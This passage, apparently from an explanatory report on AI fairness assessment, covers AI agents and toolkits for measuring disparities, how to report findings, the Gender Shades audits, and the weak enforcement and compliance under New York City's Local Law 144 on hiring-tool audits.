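Both agents used OpenAI models from April 2025, which are much weaker than current ones, so these failure rates probably don't apply to the latest agents. The experiment also tested whether the agents could build a fair classifier, which is harder than running a toolkit on existing predictions. Researchers have published little about how accurately current agents do this simpler task with Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360.

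One small comparison supports leaving the calculations to conventional software. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) analysed how sex affected exam results in the records of 395 students, and how much of the effect came through study time. A language model working directly from the records miscalculated the total effect and drew a wrong conclusion about study time. Having a separate program do the calculations and the model write only the report used about a third as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). It also protected privacy better, because the model didn't need to see individual students' records. This was only one example, but separating the calculations from the reporting makes sense for any assessment that a team may have to defend.

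Agents can also review code for bias. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that decides which inputs a program may use, checks whether the code relies on forbidden ones such as race or religion, and rewrites the code if it does. This can catch an explicit rule that treats people differently, but the review doesn't run the program, so it can't measure a disparity that arises through a permitted input such as a postcode.

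A team considering an agent can first test it as it would a new toolkit, on data for which the team already knows the correct disparity. For the real assessment, the team should specify the groups and the metric instead of just asking the agent to be fair. Before anyone relies on the report, a person should check that every figure in it came from a program that actually ran.

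## Reporting the findings and getting them acted on

A fairness assessment has no effect until someone with authority over the system learns of the result and responds. That person needs to know which decision the auditor or team assessed, how strong the evidence is and what remains unknown. An invented example for a model that screens CVs might read as follows:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
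| Decision assessed | Whether the model passes a CV to a recruiter, for sales jobs, January to June 2026 |
| Groups | 1,200 men and 800 women, as they described themselves; 40 other applicants did not state their sex |
| Data source | The company's applicant records and the output of model version 4.2 |
| Metrics | Selection rates of 30% for men (360 people) and 22% for women (176); a gap of 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 12 |
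| Not tested | Race, age and disability; recruiters' later decisions; how well rejected applicants would have done the job |
| Who must respond | The head of recruitment, who decides by 1 September whether to keep using the model |

The list of what was not tested keeps readers from assuming that a reassuring result about sex also holds for race. The last row is easy to leave out, but without it every manager can agree with the findings and wait for someone else to act.

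A manager mainly needs the consequences and the options. If the model had selected women at the men's rate, 64 more women would have reached a recruiter (240 instead of 176). The report can compare responses such as a new cut-off, a retrained model or no model at all. The best response may be a change outside the software. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) examined recruitment at two organisations and suggested remedies such as independent review and collective decisions. Staff thought most of the remedies were appropriate but warned that local circumstances might hinder them.

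A regulator needs enough detail to repeat the calculation, including the counts, the formula, the software versions and the number of records left out. The public will more easily understand plain frequencies, such as "the model put forward 22 of every 100 women and 30 of every 100 men". Applicants also need to know how to complain or ask for a different selection process.

External auditors can't give a company's manager a deadline. They can name the company, send it the findings before publication and print its reply.

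### Checklists, dashboards and management demand

A checklist can make fairness assessment part of a company's normal procedure. Madaio and co-authors designed one with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They concluded that a checklist could formalise improvised efforts and strengthen the position of employees who raise concerns. Their checklist covers six stages, from imagining a system to monitoring it after launch. If a system fails the team's fairness criteria after launch, a team following the checklist is supposed to revise it or, if that is impossible, document why and consider shutting it down.

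Companies still have to adapt a general checklist to their own products. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations how they had done this or would do it. One participant liked a question about who would gain or lose power through the system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. The same participant wanted to add fairness to existing privacy reviews because staff were tired of reviews. That could save time, but fairness might then get less attention than privacy.

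Most participants expected project or product managers to adapt the checklist, because those managers already handled compliance. But many did not know who should decide whether the team had completed an item. One said, "we don't have a clear owner of this," and some suggested appointing an approver. The discussion could be useful in itself. For example, a data science manager described reminding colleagues, later in a project, why they had agreed to include race or gender in the model.

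The study relied on interviews of about an hour, and only three participants had used this checklist before. The interviews show what work a checklist creates, but not whether the finished products are fairer.

Dashboards are most useful after launch, when managers need to see whether a disparity is growing. They should show each group's size, rate and confidence interval, because a colour code alone can hide a problem. Suppose a dashboard shows green whenever the ratio of selection rates is at least 0.80. If the CV model had selected 200 women (25%), compared with 30% of men, the ratio would be 0.83 and the dashboard would show green, although 40 fewer women would reach a recruiter than at the men's rate.

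Neither tool is likely to achieve much unless managers ask for the results. Deng et al. found that practitioners already want findings they can explain to non-technical colleagues. A manager who refuses to approve a launch without an assessment gives the team a reason to make time for one. If the manager asks only about the launch date, people may keep quiet about problems. Earlier research by Madaio et al. found that pressure to release products quickly discouraged practitioners from raising ethical concerns.

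### The criticism that toolkits neglect power

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) argued that toolkits give people little help with these organisational problems. They analysed the content and documentation of 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates they found in 2021. Sixteen came from technology companies. The collection included Fairlearn and the What-If Tool, along with checklists, cards and workshop guides.

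The toolkits mostly presented ethics as technical work for individual data scientists or engineering teams. Many told users to consult affected people, but few explained how to find them, how to consult them or what influence they should have. The toolkits also gave little advice on what to do if a manager overruled the user. A data scientist who followed every instruction and found a serious disparity could still have no way to delay the launch.

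A few toolkits take another approach. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, for example, gives community groups questions to ask policymakers and software vendors. Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkit designers support non-technical work, help users involve people without technical training, and treat ethics as a matter of collective action.

Fairlearn's developers accept much of this. Their user guide describes fairness as sociotechnical, meaning it depends on people and institutions as well as software. It says metrics can't capture aspects of fairness such as justice and due process, and warns against moving a solution from one social setting to another without checking that it still fits. The project also defines unfairness by harm to people, whatever the cause or intent.

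Fairlearn's advice to consider the social context is a good answer to the charge that it reduces fairness to a number. It only partly answers the criticism about power, because it doesn't give employees the authority to act on it. A free software library can't give anyone that authority, so the employer bears more of the responsibility than the toolkit's developers. Wong and colleagues studied what the toolkits contained, not how people used them, and some teams may already have procedures that fill the gaps in the toolkits.

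### What publicity achieved in Gender Shades

Outsiders can put pressure on a company by publishing their results. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people as male or female from a photograph. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by sex and skin tone, and ran them through each company's software.

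Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Same group, second test | Lighter-skinned men, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
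| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three named companies had released new versions by the second test, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed below 1%, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making their products worse for that group. Amazon and Kairos still made many errors on darker-skinned women, even after six months of publicity about their competitors.

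Raji and Buolamwini's findings are good evidence that naming a company can lead it to improve, but they don't prove that publicity caused the whole improvement. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies might have been improving too. The named companies also knew which test they would be judged on, and might have improved less on other photographs. Amazon objected that the test covered its facial analysis feature, not the face-matching feature that police used.

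Better accuracy also doesn't settle whether police should use such software at all. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. The audits had helped draw attention to the subject, but their influence can't be separated from that of the protests.

### New York City's compulsory audits

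New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial systems. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or "substantially" assists with them. Each year, employers must get an independent audit of the tool and post a summary online. They must also tell candidates that they use it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

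For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. In the example that American Legal Publishing prints with the city's rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979.

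If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of women and 15% of men are selected, and the women's impact ratio is 0.33.

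The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool that does badly. The rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out.

#### Who pays the auditor

The employer chooses and pays the auditor. According to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the auditor can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits and found that they disagreed about what independence required. Some employers had conducted early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent. Some auditors advised clients on reducing bias, while others thought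 giving such advice was incompatible with auditing.

Auditors often struggled to get data, because the law applies to employers but software vendors usually hold the records. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. An auditor said it would be possible to "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the auditor would not do so.

#### How few employers published audits

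For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 notices.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to fall under the law, so two companies using the same software can reach different conclusions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law, the researchers call it "null compliance."

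An employer may also have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, while a poor impact ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may help to explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but the counts make it 98%.)

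#### Audits that lend false assurance

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published by November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result because one audit can contain many ratios.

The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had more people with unknown details than with known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate. If the tool selected s of the group's n known members, and x applicants have unknown details, the rate must lie between:

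s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Both limits assume that all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to the group being measured. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the CV example, the tool selected 176 of 800 women, and 40 applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate could be from 21% to 26%, still below the men's 30%. With 400 unknown applicants, it could be from 15% to 48%, and the audit could no longer show which sex had the higher rate.

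By this method, 70% of the impact ratios the researchers could check might really have been below 0.8. They acknowledge this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits used invented data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the results did not measure how the tool treats people. Another audit, based entirely on test data, used a dashboard with green, yellow and red ratings, and every result was green. One auditor said tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic details were missing.

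A public summary can mislead people in the same way. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* tells candidates that its annual audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". An audit can help an employer comply with Local Law 144, but it can't show that a tool complies with every discrimination law. The required calculations leave out age and disability, for example.

To make audits more useful, Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard machine-readable format and a rule against overwriting old results. They also want each audit to state the tool's version, the date of first use and the period its data cover.

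#### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached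 the department, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department accepted most of the recommendations, including better complaint handling and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* predicted that the department would be more aggressive in its enforcement generally, with a new commissioner and more money and staff. It is unclear how much of that effort will go to Local Law 144.

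### Legal pressure in late 2026

The Digital Omnibus gave European companies more time to meet the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Federal pressure has weakened in the United States. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a group, even unintentionally. The later moves against the four-fifths rule followed the same policy. However, an executive order can't repeal the employment law that Congress passed, so workers can still bring such cases themselves.

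Some states are moving in the opposite direction. National Law Review (2026) reports that since 1 January 2026 Illinois has required notices about AI in employment decisions and banned its discriminatory use. Connecticut has also passed a broad AI law. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

There is little direct evidence of how these changes have affected company fairness teams. Practitioners in Madaio and colleagues' study tried to attach fairness work to compliance procedures, so a later deadline may make it harder for them to get time and money for that work. But some companies avoided testing because they feared that any disparity they found would become evidence against them, and weaker federal enforcement could reduce that fear. A company that hires in several states still has reason to test, since it remains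 subject to state law and could face a private lawsuit.
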